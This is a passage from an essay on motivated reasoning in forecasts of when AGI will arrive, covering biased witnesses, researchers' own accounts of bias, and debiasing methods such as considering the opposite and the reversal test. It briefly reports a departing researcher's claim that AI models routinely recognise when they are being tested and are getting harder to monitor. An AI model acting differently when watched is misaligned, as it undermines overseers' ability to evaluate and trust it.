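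The selection problem is less serious because some people who stayed agree with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about what staff believe, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he considers the risk from present models low but worries about what self-improving AI may lead to. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned. Nolan also mentions a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI development.

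These statements fit the theory that personal stakes affect what company staff think follows from the danger, but not the theory that stakes keep them from seeing it. Marks attributed the continued building to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon said much the same about Anthropic, where he thought people understood what was at stake but believed nobody else would act responsibly. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the belief to examine for bias is the low opinion that each company's staff have of their rivals. That opinion is convenient for all of them, but they can't all be right that their own company is the most responsible.

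Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Rai reports in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) that Benton wants companies to obtain independent assessments of whether they meet minimum standards. METR carries out independent assessments, so his new job may influence his view of their value. He would presumably answer that he is joining METR because he thinks they matter, and it is hard for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

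Lists of people who have quit over AI safety can misleadingly make those people seem to agree about timelines. Two researchers who resigned in February 2026 often appear on them. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, which have nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic saying that the world was in peril and that it was hard to let values govern actions.

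In October Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, especially better access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted. He also quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and carried on working. This fatalism is another convenient belief, because researchers who think the race can't be stopped have no reason to give up their jobs to try to stop it.

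Bengio says that he too once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing his work, and he still has a stake of his own. In his letter he goes on to recruit for LawZero and similar organisations, which he says lack "time, and people like you". To be consistent, a reader who dismisses company staff because they own shares should also dismiss Bengio because he is hiring. It would be better to dismiss neither and consider how much weight to give each person's word.

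### How much to discount an interested witness

Suppose you think it equally likely that AGI will arrive soon or not. An expert with no stake in the matter would say "soon" 90% of the time if that were true and 20% of the time if it were false. When she says it, you should multiply your odds by the ratio of those two figures:

1 × 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%.

A second expert has money and friendships that depend on AGI arriving early. He would also say "soon" 90% of the time if AGI were coming soon, but 60% of the time if it were not. The ratio is 1.5, so his statement should raise your confidence in early AGI only to 60%. The table adds two more cases and shows what you should believe if a witness says "not soon" instead.

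| Witness | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Your probability after "soon" | Your probability after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Interested | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Either of these, equally likely | 90% | 40% | 69% | 14% |
| Interested, and very reluctant to say "not soon" | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |

The statement of an expert with a stake in the outcome is weaker evidence, but it still slightly favours early AGI. If he said "soon" equally often whether or not it was true, his statement would be no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 50%. It could be evidence for late AGI only if he were more likely to say "soon" when it was false, and wanting an outcome doesn't normally have that effect. Alexander made this point to Taylor with the rationalist proverb "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". Learning that executives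 are biased towards early dates should return you to what you would have thought if they had said nothing.

Often you only suspect that a witness is biased. If you think the witness is equally likely to be independent or to have a stake in the answer, hearing them say "soon" should move your probability to 69%. Treating every suspicion as proven discards evidence. Outsiders may have made this mistake when they discounted company researchers' reports that AI was speeding up their work.

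The last row of the table shows why admissions against interest are such strong evidence. When someone who almost never says "not soon" does say it, you learn more than you would from hearing it from the independent expert. The same reasoning applies to Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. That remark seems unlikely to help a company about to sell its shares, though a safety researcher may gain standing from being frank.

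Several people with a stake in the answer can be convincing together. If hearing one of them say "soon" should raise your probability of short timelines from 50% to 60%, hearing five say it should raise it to 88% if each judged the evidence independently, but only to 60% if four are repeating the fifth. Colleagues at one company, or friends in one community, are usually somewhere in between, and Herd thinks this kind of double counting seriously inflates confidence in discussions of AI.

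None of the percentages in the table comes from data. Readers have to choose them, and could easily assign the interested expert's figures to everyone on the other side.

### When motives are relevant

A personal stake matters most when the listener has to take someone's word. If a researcher says that unpublished results convinced her AGI is near, her shares and her reputation are among the few things an outsider can examine. Her stake matters much less once she publishes the results.

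Motives also matter when people disagree about whom to trust with a decision. Whether Anthropic should judge the safety of its own models depends partly on what Anthropic stands to lose by finding them unsafe. Benton makes this type of argument when he predicts that competition will lead companies to underinvest in safety. One can check his prediction against what companies spend and how they respond to accidents, without guessing what any employee privately believes.

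Alleging bias instead of replying to an argument evades the question it raises, because the answer doesn't depend on who asked. Saying that Bengio needs recruits doesn't settle whether safety teams are slowing the race enough. A critic could also answer Hubinger by saying that he owns shares, as anyone who has been at Anthropic for more than six months probably does, but would still need to address whether a more cautious company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped.

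Even accurate accusations of motivated reasoning can do damage, because they tend to make the accused defensive and divide people into camps, which gives both sides another reason to protect what they have already said. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, who had studied cognitive bias for years, thought that keeping quiet about people's motives would also distort the debate. This person's compromise was to mention the motives on one's own side whenever raising those on the other. For people worried about AI, these include loyalty to the group and the wish to be proved right.

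## First-person reports of bias

Outsiders can only guess at a forecaster's motives, but a few people have described their own. Their accounts can suggest that a motive exists and what it is like to have it, but not how common it is.

### Wanting AI to matter

One Effective Altruism Forum user had thought of working on AI safety, then lost confidence that AI threatened humanity at all. A background in mathematics and computer science had already brought the user respect, enjoyable work and good prospects. Only cosmic significance was missing, and AI risk offered it because, if the danger were real, the user's work might decide whether the universe ended up lifeless or full of happiness.

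The user also blamed two other errors, misleading language and anchoring. The term "self-driving car" suggests an agent with intentions, so the user tried "pre-driven car" instead, and found that no argument for AI risk stayed convincing after this kind of translation. Anchoring is the tendency for familiar numbers to pull an estimate towards them. People usually write probabilities as percentages with a few digits, so a tiny probability looks absurd to them, while they readily accept enormous figures for how many people the universe could hold.

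The user had three explanations and no way to tell how much the wish for significance had contributed. The correction was also very large. The user thought there was a good argument, so far only in rough draft, that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective. Someone who started at one in ten would need about 49 independent pieces of evidence, each favouring failure by ten to one, to reach that figure. Noticing a wish is a reason to remove its effect, which might mean lowering the estimate from 10% to 5%. The translation into the language of pre-driven cars also works less well now, because Coxon told Axios that AI models routinely recognise when researchers are testing them, which is hard to express in those terms.

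Kaj Sotala, who had tested the Maes-Garreau law with Armstrong, describes hope rather than ambition. In *Why I no longer identify as transhumanist* (Sotala, 2024), he recalls expecting technology to bring abundance and cure ageing, and AI to solve any remaining problems. Fear of death was a big part of this. He also thinks the hope held off anxiety and depression that had nothing to do with AI. He told a LessWrong reader who questioned him that he had been hoping, perhaps subconsciously, to get AI sooner so that it would fix what was making him anxious, though therapy turned out to work better.

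No model based on age and health would include relief from anxiety as a stake. But Sotala reports that he wanted an early date, not that he expected one, and he doesn't say that his timeline changed when the wish faded. He also had other reasons to lose interest. Progress seemed slow, he hadn't enjoyed research on AI strategy, and he had come to doubt that there is a lasting self that death would end. He now thinks AI is more likely to turn out badly than well, which would make almost anyone less eager for it.

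One commenter suspected motivated cognition in the new view rather than the old one. The commenter argued that people who give up on AI alignment work often rebuild their beliefs around whatever makes giving up comfortable. Sotala answered that he had only dropped a label that no longer described what he did. He still admired many transhumanist ideals and thought AI was clearly the most important thing in the near future. Another reader had gone through much the same disappointment and change of mind about the self but remained a transhumanist.

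Sotala can check part of his memory against a passage he wrote in 2009, which he quotes, about enthusiasts who tire of mailing-list debates and turn to practical work. The passage confirms that his disillusionment began early, but it does not mention fearing death.

### Wanting it not to be true

Another Effective Altruism Forum user listed reasons for hesitating to believe that AI was both fairly near and very dangerous, then sorted them by whether they ought to affect the estimate. Among the reasons that shouldn't, the user wanted children and found it painful to think that AI might be the most likely cause of their dying young. The user also liked contrarian positions and was somewhat sad to see a varied movement send its most talented people into one cause. Another reason was that the user hated being wrong in public, and people who predict doom risk embarrassment with no chance of vindication,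 since nobody would survive to see that they were right.

The reasons that might deserve weight were that nobody understands the future of AI well, that many intelligent people disagree about it, that the future might not be good enough to be worth saving, and that AI risk resembles religious stories in which salvation or ruin is coming soon.

The user noticed that their suspicion would have led them to dismiss everyone who feared AI. AI experts seemed suspect because their conclusion made their own field so important, and everyone else seemed to know too little. After noticing this, the user mostly dropped the worry. A reader then pointed out that experts and novices might both be drawn to AI because it is exciting, so some of the suspicion could still be justified.

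The exercise mainly covered motives for doubt. It left out the wish to agree with respected friends, which would push the other way. Anyone who removes only the biases against a conclusion will end up more confident in it. One of the user's arguments against being contrarian was that effective altruists are talented, so their shared view is more likely to be right. That argument is reasonable, but group loyalty would produce it too.

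Bengio had more to lose, because if the danger was real, his own research had contributed to it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and by summer 2023 he was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years.

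He attributes his earlier attitude to the wish, which most researchers share, to see themselves as good people doing useful work. TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust, and that he compared the experience to being told you have been building a bomb.

New evidence alone could explain most of the change in Bengio's predicted date. The median date in AI Impacts' surveys of conference authors moved more than a decade earlier between 2022 and 2023, and few of those authors can have gone through a similar crisis. Bengio had also spent over two years on a method that might give neural networks deliberate reasoning, the main ability he thought they lacked, so he had private reasons to think they might gain it. His self-image better explains why he had thought so little about the danger before.

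Bengio's feelings may now bias him toward overestimating the risk instead. He writes that he can't ignore what might happen to his grandchild, and fear for a child could have that effect. But the boy was 20 months old when Bengio wrote this, so he was born about a year before ChatGPT appeared, and his birth alone didn't change Bengio's mind. Bengio says biases are most likely still affecting his thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

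Despair could be one of those emotions. In *Requiem for a transhuman timeline*, a LessWrong user describes a "death trance" that pushes the community's reasoning towards hopelessness while seeming like good judgment, and traces it back to 2012 or earlier. The user misses looking forward to a glorious future, and so has a stake in thinking that the pessimists are wrong.

### Yudkowsky's years as an accelerationist

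The most detailed account comes from Yudkowsky, who spent several years trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible and now wants a global ban on building it. In *Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he describes growing up believing that people who warned about new technology were usually ignorant or protecting their own interests. He thought the future could endanger individual lives but not humanity's survival.

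*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out an argument he used in 1997. Let q be the probability that life has a meaning. If it has none, every action is worth zero, so the expected value of any action is

q × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − q) × 0.

Yudkowsky once reasoned that if life has no meaning, every choice has the same value, so he left that possibility out of his calculation. Philosophers had failed to find life's meaning in 2,500 years, so he concluded that people needed a superintelligence to find it for them, and that building one was therefore right. The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would look for such a meaning or care about it. Yudkowsky was good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and he thinks he would have found this one if he had wanted to. He also thinks he held the views he liked to a lower standard.

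In 1997 or 1998, during a debate about nanotechnology, he realised that humanity could go extinct. He told himself that he must have missed this because he was too attached to the benefits he expected. But this diagnosis hardly changed his plans. He decided that AI had to come as fast as possible so that it would arrive before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to do what he already intended.

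Yudkowsky's messages from 1998 support this part of the story. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, he imagined a supremely gifted programmer finishing the code and looking out at the "Final Dawn". In a follow-up, he gave reasons for not waiting, including that he couldn't rely on the world surviving that long.

By 2001 Yudkowsky had begun to work on making AI safe, at first as a contingency plan. He could admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, that his original idea was wrong without having to rethink his whole strategy. He did rethink it in late 2002, when, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a better understanding of optimisation let him see what his 1997 designs would really have done. He thinks he had put off stopping mainly because he couldn't bear to say that he wasn't ready to write code. Saying so lowered a person's status among AGI researchers,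 and he shared their attitude. He had also acknowledged that the project could fail and kill everyone, but he hadn't felt it.

Yudkowsky's old forecasts show a pattern that he doesn't discuss in these essays. Torres (2025), in *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, reports that Yudkowsky predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come in 2021, and soon changed this to 2025. In the early 2000s he expected his own institute to build a superintelligence, perhaps as early as 2008. Torres is a hostile critic, but if the dates are right, the forecast moved much closer once the project was Yudkowsky's own. Wishful thinking could explain that, but so could people's tendency to underestimate how long their own work will take.

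Yudkowsky's hopes stayed much the same while his conclusion about speed reversed. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he and Soares write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. The reversal is therefore hard to explain by a change in what he wanted, which fits his claim that an argument persuaded him. But his circumstances had changed. By 2002 he was already working on AI safety, and the belief that safety is extremely hard made that work more important.

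Yudkowsky's younger brother died in November 2004, two years after Yudkowsky gave up his earlier plan. On a page about the death, Yudkowsky (2004) calls death a great evil that he will oppose whenever he can, and says he would create a world where people lived forever if he could. He still didn't return to the plan. A death that has already happened doesn't change the best launch date in Bostrom's model, though it may make future deaths harder to ignore. A forecaster's own illness would be a better test, but it is hard to find first-person accounts of an illness changing how fast someone wanted AI.

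### Joining and leaving AI companies

Most of these people were looking back on beliefs they had given up. Joe Carlsmith, who had once put the risk of an AI disaster at about 5%, wrote about his possible biases before they had time to affect his views. In November 2025 he moved from the funder Open Philanthropy to Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit percentage chance that AI destroys humanity's future, and wrote that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

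He expected his colleagues, his salary and his shares to put pressure on his judgment. He had already published his main views, so readers can compare them with what he says later. But he declined to promise that he wouldn't move towards his colleagues' opinions, because they might teach him something. If his estimate of the risk falls, readers won't be able to tell from this comparison whether he learned something or gave in to the pressure.

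A commenter asked why someone in such a role would accept shares when judging a model unsafe could cost him huge sums. Carlsmith replied that he would keep the shares for now and continue thinking about it. He wanted money to donate, but also to have security, help his family and perhaps raise children. He distinguished the danger that the shares might distort his view of what was best for the world from the danger that he might see what was best and have a reason to do something else.

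Another Anthropic employee in the discussion reported almost never noticing the value of their shares when they argued internally for something that would cost the company money. A reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so failing to notice an influence is poor evidence against it. The employee accepted that outsiders needn't be convinced, but had also offered better evidence. They had pledged half their shares to charity, and thought that someone whose actions depended on the value of those shares would put much more effort into reducing their taxes.

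The employee thought that friends and colleagues distorted the employee's judgment far more than shares did, and guessed that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco had at least ten times as much effect as the shares. The employee may be right, but was relying on the same self-knowledge that the reader had just questioned.

Coxon left Anthropic ten months after Carlsmith announced he was joining. He told Axios that he quit because AI models were getting harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its rivals, but he left because he expected the race would eventually force it to cut corners. The two men agree that the danger is serious but differ about whether a worried person should work at Anthropic, and each has an obvious reason to believe that he chose well.

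### How far to trust these accounts

If Kunda is right, a wish affects what people remember and when they stop looking for evidence, so the bias is hard for them to notice. Bengio and Yudkowsky both describe something like this. Bengio writes that it had never crossed his mind to ask whether some knowledge could be dangerous. Yudkowsky managed never to see the possibility of extinction, rather than rejecting it. People can report such an oversight only after they recognize it, and by then they are relying on memory.

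Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't trust his reconstruction of his younger self, and he asks people not to make him reread his old writing because it is too painful. His accounts also vary. In 2008 he wrote at length about status and emotional attachment, but his one-sentence summary of the same years, in recent work with Soares, mentions only his realization that safety wouldn't come automatically. People can even dispute what they said at the time. Futurism's *Inventor's Remorse* quotes Bengio telling the BBC in 2023 that "you could say I feel lost", but Bengio denies telling the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost.

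People who change their minds tend to see bias in the belief they gave up. The forum user who stopped believing in AI risk blamed a wish for significance, while Bengio, who started believing in it, blamed a wish to feel good about his work. Both may be right about themselves, but explaining the change this way also makes the new belief look more reliable, because it suggests that they have overcome their bias rather than that they may change their minds again. One reader asked Yudkowsky how much his past failures had lowered his confidence in his current thinking, and it is fair to ask the same of anyone who has changed their mind.

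The number of first-person reports is almost no evidence of how common the bias is. Suppose that wishes distort the timelines of 600 forecasters in every 1,000, that one in ten of them notices, and that one in 20 of those who notice writes about it. That gives three posts. If only 60 forecasters were biased but all of them noticed, there would also be three posts. People who look for a bias and find none rarely write about it, and psychologists have found that most people think they are less biased than others.

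Some motives are also less respectable than others, and people probably admit the wish to live less often than they feel it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people who would risk everyone's life for their own immortality to cartoon villains, and the LessWrong user who wanted AGI timed for their own survival had met suspicion for saying so.

People have recognised such motives in themselves, and often disliked them, so the motives are more than accusations made by opponents. Their accounts also include motives that an outsider looking only at shares and salaries would miss, such as wanting children or hoping that AI will cure one's anxiety. Money has a small part in most of the accounts, perhaps because it matters less than outsiders suppose, or because it is harder to admit to.

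## Proposed ways to reduce the bias, and how well they work

A forecaster who notices that she has a motive still doesn't know how far it has moved her estimate. Psychologists, philosophers and rationalists have proposed ways to correct for bias without knowing its size. Researchers have tested some of these, but mostly on errors that have little to do with wanting a particular answer, and apparently never on AI timelines.

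### Considering the opposite

Telling people to be fair seems to do little to reduce bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, traced several biases to a failure to think of possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one with evidence that it does and one with evidence against. People usually find the study that supports their view more convincing and end up surer of that view. The researchers told some readers to be as objective as they could, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Readers told to be objective were about as biased as those given no instructions, while those told to consider the opposite showed little or no bias.

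A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, gave similar results. Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across the two experiments, but those in the first cared about the answer, which makes this the best-supported method here for reducing motivated error specifically.

A forecaster could ask the same question about the latest evidence on AI. If she expects AGI soon, she might welcome METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. That estimate relies on redacted evidence from one company, so she should ask whether she would trust it if it had shown no speed-up. Someone who expects AGI late might prefer Naam's figures on how AI companies' staff use AI. Those figures include little or nothing from Anthropic, so he should ask whether he would have accepted that gap if they had shown AI handling longer tasks.

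Listing counterarguments also reduces some errors that don't come from wishful thinking. In a real-world study of anchoring, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. A forecaster who has heard "2027" every day for a year could list reasons why that date might be wrong before giving her own estimate.

Trying to think of too many arguments against a belief can strengthen it. In 2002 Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker told people how an event had turned out and asked them to list either two or ten ways it could have gone differently. Those asked for ten thought the actual outcome had been more predictable, apparently because they found the task hard and inferred that there were few alternatives. Similarly, somebody who struggles to think of a tenth argument for late AGI could become more convinced that it will come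 early.

### Leaving a line of retreat

People may avoid looking for opposing evidence because they can't face what it would mean. In *Leave a Line of Retreat*, Yudkowsky proposes that before judging whether an unpleasant idea is true, you imagine the world in which it is true and work out what you would do there. The idea is then less frightening when you look at the evidence. He introduces the method with the story of a woman who told him that she didn't believe in cryonics because the soul wouldn't stay with a frozen body. She had apparently never wondered how she knew this until he asked.

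A 70-year-old who hopes for AGI by 2032 would imagine that it will arrive in 2060. She might decide to see more of her grandchildren, finish her will and look into brain preservation. These steps would reduce both her fear and her stake in when AGI arrives. A student who dreads early AGI would imagine that it will arrive in 2029 and decide whether she would still start her degree. An employee of a safety organisation might have to imagine that AGI is 50 years away and that she needs another career.

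Asking people to visualise a different reality is meant to make them willing to look at the evidence. A LessWrong reader objected, in *Seq Rerun Leave a Line of Retreat*, that it isn't a good argument and could work only temporarily, on someone who had no reasons for their belief. That complaint would be fair if the method were meant to persuade. A more serious worry is that a forecaster who vividly imagines AGI in 2060 may find that date likelier as a result. In the World Cup experiments described earlier, simply drawing attention to a team made people rate its chances more highly. The forecaster could reduce the problem by imagining an early date in as much detail.

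Nobody seems to have tested the method in a trial. Yudkowsky later described his 2001 contingency plan as a line of retreat from his belief that AI should come as fast as possible. He didn't use it until late 2002, so the method worked slowly even for its inventor.

Admitting a preference can also serve as a line of retreat. Someone who wants faster AI to live longer may feel that only a low risk could justify this, and so talk himself into a low estimate. If he can say "I think the risk is 30%, and I want it anyway because I'm ill", he no longer needs the estimate to be low. Others may think worse of him, but they can then debate a more honest estimate.

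### Changing one detail

Julia Galef, who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, offers thought experiments for catching motivated cognition in her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*. In each, you imagine that one fact about your situation were different and see whether your judgment changes. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* lists five, which the next table applies to AI.

| Galef's test | What an AI forecaster could ask |
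|---|---|
| Double standard | Would I excuse this missed forecast if an opponent had made it? |
| Outsider | Would I give the same date if I had no history in this field? |
| Conformity | Would I still expect AGI by 2030 if my friends stopped expecting it? |
| Selective sceptic | Would I trust this benchmark if it favoured the other side? |
| Status quo | If AI were progressing at half its present speed, would I want to double it? |

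In *Useful thought experiments*, Dahlgren asks what would happen to her view if Yudkowsky declared that AI wasn't such a big threat after all. Some change would be reasonable, because he knows the subject and would presumably have found a reason. The answer is worrying only if she would drop her belief before hearing his reason.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Galef's book, she had learned that warning people about confirmation bias doesn't work, even with good explanations and plenty of examples, so she concentrated on emotions and identity. The selective sceptic test is close to the instruction that worked for Lord and colleagues, so their result gives it some support. The other tests rely more on people predicting their own reactions, and someone with a strong wish can easily convince herself that she would believe the same thing without it.

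The effective altruist Gregory Lewis suggested looking for a different warning sign, which he called suspicious convergence. His example is a man who loves opera and argues that donating to it is the best way to support the arts. When a friend says she cares about human welfare instead, he tells her that donating to opera is best for that too. The best option by one standard is rarely the best by another, so we should suspect that he settled on opera first and then looked for reasons to support it.

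AI forecasters should be similarly wary if they conclude that the best date for humanity is also the best date for them. In the simplified model from earlier, a woman with 40 years left should want to wait about nine years for her own sake and 39 years for humanity's. If she reports that nine years is best for both, she needs to explain why. So does a researcher at an AI company who concludes that the safest option for the world is also the one that lets him keep his job.

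Sometimes convergence has an explanation, as in the earlier example of the selfish woman and the altruist who both wanted to wait nine years. Convergence is a reason to ask what caused the agreement, and it stops being suspicious once someone gives a good answer.

### The reversal test and the speed of AI

People who oppose slowing AI down may simply be used to its present pace. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as a mistaken preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. To check for it, we can ask someone who thinks a change in one direction would be bad whether the opposite change would be bad too. If they think so, they should explain why the present position can't be improved in either direction. If they can't, they may have status quo bias. Few of the values a quantity could take are likely to be better than all the values near them,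 so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss proposals to raise human intelligence, but they also apply the reversal test to extending the human lifespan. The US President's Council on Bioethics had expressed misgivings about longer lives but said it wouldn't want to shorten them. It denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but never explained why a change in either direction would be worse.

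Suppose that superintelligence is nine years away and an engineer opposes delaying it by five years. We can ask whether he would also oppose bringing it forward by five years. If he would welcome that, he isn't attached to the present pace, but he has to defend a launch in four years, with five years less safety research. If he opposes both changes, he has to explain why nine years is better than both four and 14.

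The simplified model shows when he could be right. The table gives the chance that a woman with 40 years left lives to see a successful launch, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Time to launch at the present pace | Five years earlier | No change | Five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 61% | 64% |
| 9 years | 60% | 64% | 62% |
| 15 years | 64% | 61% | 57% |

She should oppose both changes only in the middle row. This is consistent if the present pace would lead to a launch in about seven to 12 years, a window five years wide. If the proposal moved the launch by one year, the window would be one year wide. As Bostrom and Ord point out in a footnote, the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. Someone who opposes a five-year delay will therefore find it harder to explain why he would also reject a change of six months in either direction.

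Bostrom and Ord describe four ways to meet the challenge. One is to argue that evolution has already found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the human heart. Evolution has not shaped the pace of AI in this way. Competition between companies largely sets that pace, and it rewards sales and speed. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about evolution, which favours reproduction whether or not it makes people's lives go well.

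Opponents of delay have a better answer in transition costs, the harms caused by making the change itself. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the pause debate, explains that computer hardware would keep improving during a pause, so companies could train much more powerful systems as soon as it ended. AI might then advance suddenly instead of gradually. That would be a reason to oppose a pause even if the present pace weren't ideal.

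A pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would extend a temporary moratorium by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. This risk matters a great deal to someone who wants to live to see a successful launch. In the first row of the table, a five-year delay raises her chance of seeing one from 61.5% to 63.6%, but even a 4% chance of the delay becoming permanent would more than cancel that gain. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would be much less troubled by a permanent pause.

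The remaining answers are weaker. An opponent of both changes could appeal to uncertainty, but Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains. He could also appeal to a person-affecting view, which would help decide whose lives count, but he would still need to show that the present pace is best for those people.

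People who want to prevent an acceleration face the same challenge. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that most signatories of a 2026 letter of that name want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, but without an extreme speed-up. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* identifies three claims behind the letter: AI companies are close to fully automating their research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and building the option to slow it down is a good response. A signatory who wants neither a pause nor an extreme speed-up can therefore answer that automated research creates a danger that today's pace doesn't. Whether that answer is right depends on the first two claims.

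Bostrom and Ord's Double Reversal Test accounts for transition costs and risk. In their example, a poison in the water supply damages everyone's brains, and a permanent gene therapy offsets the damage. Years later the poison disappears, leaving people more intelligent than they were originally. Anyone who would not want to put the poison back should accept that higher intelligence is good, even if they had opposed raising it directly.

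For AI, suppose an earthquake destroys chip factories and threatens to delay superintelligence by five years. Governments fund extra research that cancels the delay, and the engineer approves. Then the factories reopen sooner than expected, so the extra research puts AI on course to arrive five years earlier than it would have without the earthquake. If the engineer wouldn't slow it back down, he seems to favour acceleration after all. If he would, he accepts that governments should sometimes slow AI deliberately, so he can't oppose delay on principle.

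None of these methods detects the wish to live. A dying man who wants superintelligence immediately would easily pass the reversal test, because he would welcome an acceleration. To examine his motive, we would have to ask whether he would still want it immediately if he stood to gain from a delay, instead of asking him about a different date.

### Training and scoring forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced much better evidence than the thought experiments. From 2011, a US intelligence research agency sponsored a competition in which five university teams forecast political and economic events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that training people in probability, putting them in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. The forecasters became better calibrated,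 so that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They also got better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

The training took less than an hour. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that over four years, people who received it had error scores 6 to 11% lower than those who didn't. Open Philanthropy found this persuasive, and its *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments* describes plans for a computer game to train its staff, who had to make many judgments that no one could check for years.

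The tournaments used Brier scores, which *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) explains with an example. If someone gives an event a 75% chance and it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125, where 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. People get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster privately gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance. Her expected score is 0.48 if she reports 40%, but 0.66 if she reports 70% to please her employer.

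Scoring therefore discourages her from exaggerating, but it won't help if hope has already made her believe the probability is 70%, because she will report that number sincerely. In the experiments described earlier, larger rewards for accuracy rarely reduced wishful thinking.

Training could also improve forecasts without reducing wishful bias. In an otherwise well-calibrated set of forecasts, wishful thinking that adds ten percentage points to each would worsen the average Brier score by 0.02 (2 × 0.1²). Cutting a typical score of 0.30 by 10% would improve it by 0.03, and a forecaster could gain all of that by looking up how often similar events had happened before, while remaining just as hopeful. Few participants had much to gain from the events they were forecasting, so the trials can't show whether the training reduces motivated error.

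In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single training session with either an educational video or a computer game with practice and personal feedback. One version covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to blame people's character for what their circumstances caused. Another covered anchoring and two other errors. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% in follow-up tests two months or more later. The videos had smaller effects.

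Motivated cognition works partly by seeking confirmation, and someone who knows about the bias blind spot may take her own motives more seriously. But most of the questions used to test the debiasing training involved hypotheses that people had no reason to care about. In 2019 Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested the training on 290 graduate students by giving them a business case modelled on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, without mentioning bias. Students who had already been trained were less likely to choose the option that a one-sided reading of the evidence supported. This suggests that the skill carries over to realistic decisions, though the students had nothing like a job or a life at stake in the case.

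Publishing scored forecasts has benefits beyond any one person's accuracy. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, recommend tournaments as a way to make debates more transparent, because everyone answers the same questions under the same rules. The scores can reveal that a group with an obvious stake was more accurate than one without, as the record of forecasts about AI showed. To use the method on AGI, a forecaster would publish a definition, a probability for each year, and some predictions that will resolve much sooner. Those earlier predictions can reveal errors in how she reads trends, but they may never test the part of her forecast that depends most on hope.

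### Betting on the end of the world

A bet gives forecasters a reason to agree on exact terms, but someone who expects extinction can't collect winnings afterwards. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) and Yudkowsky solved this by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay Yudkowsky $100 up front in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface then.

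Over 13 years, doubling the money requires a yearly return r that satisfies

(1 + r)¹³ = 2, so r = 2^(1/13) − 1, or about 5.5% above inflation.

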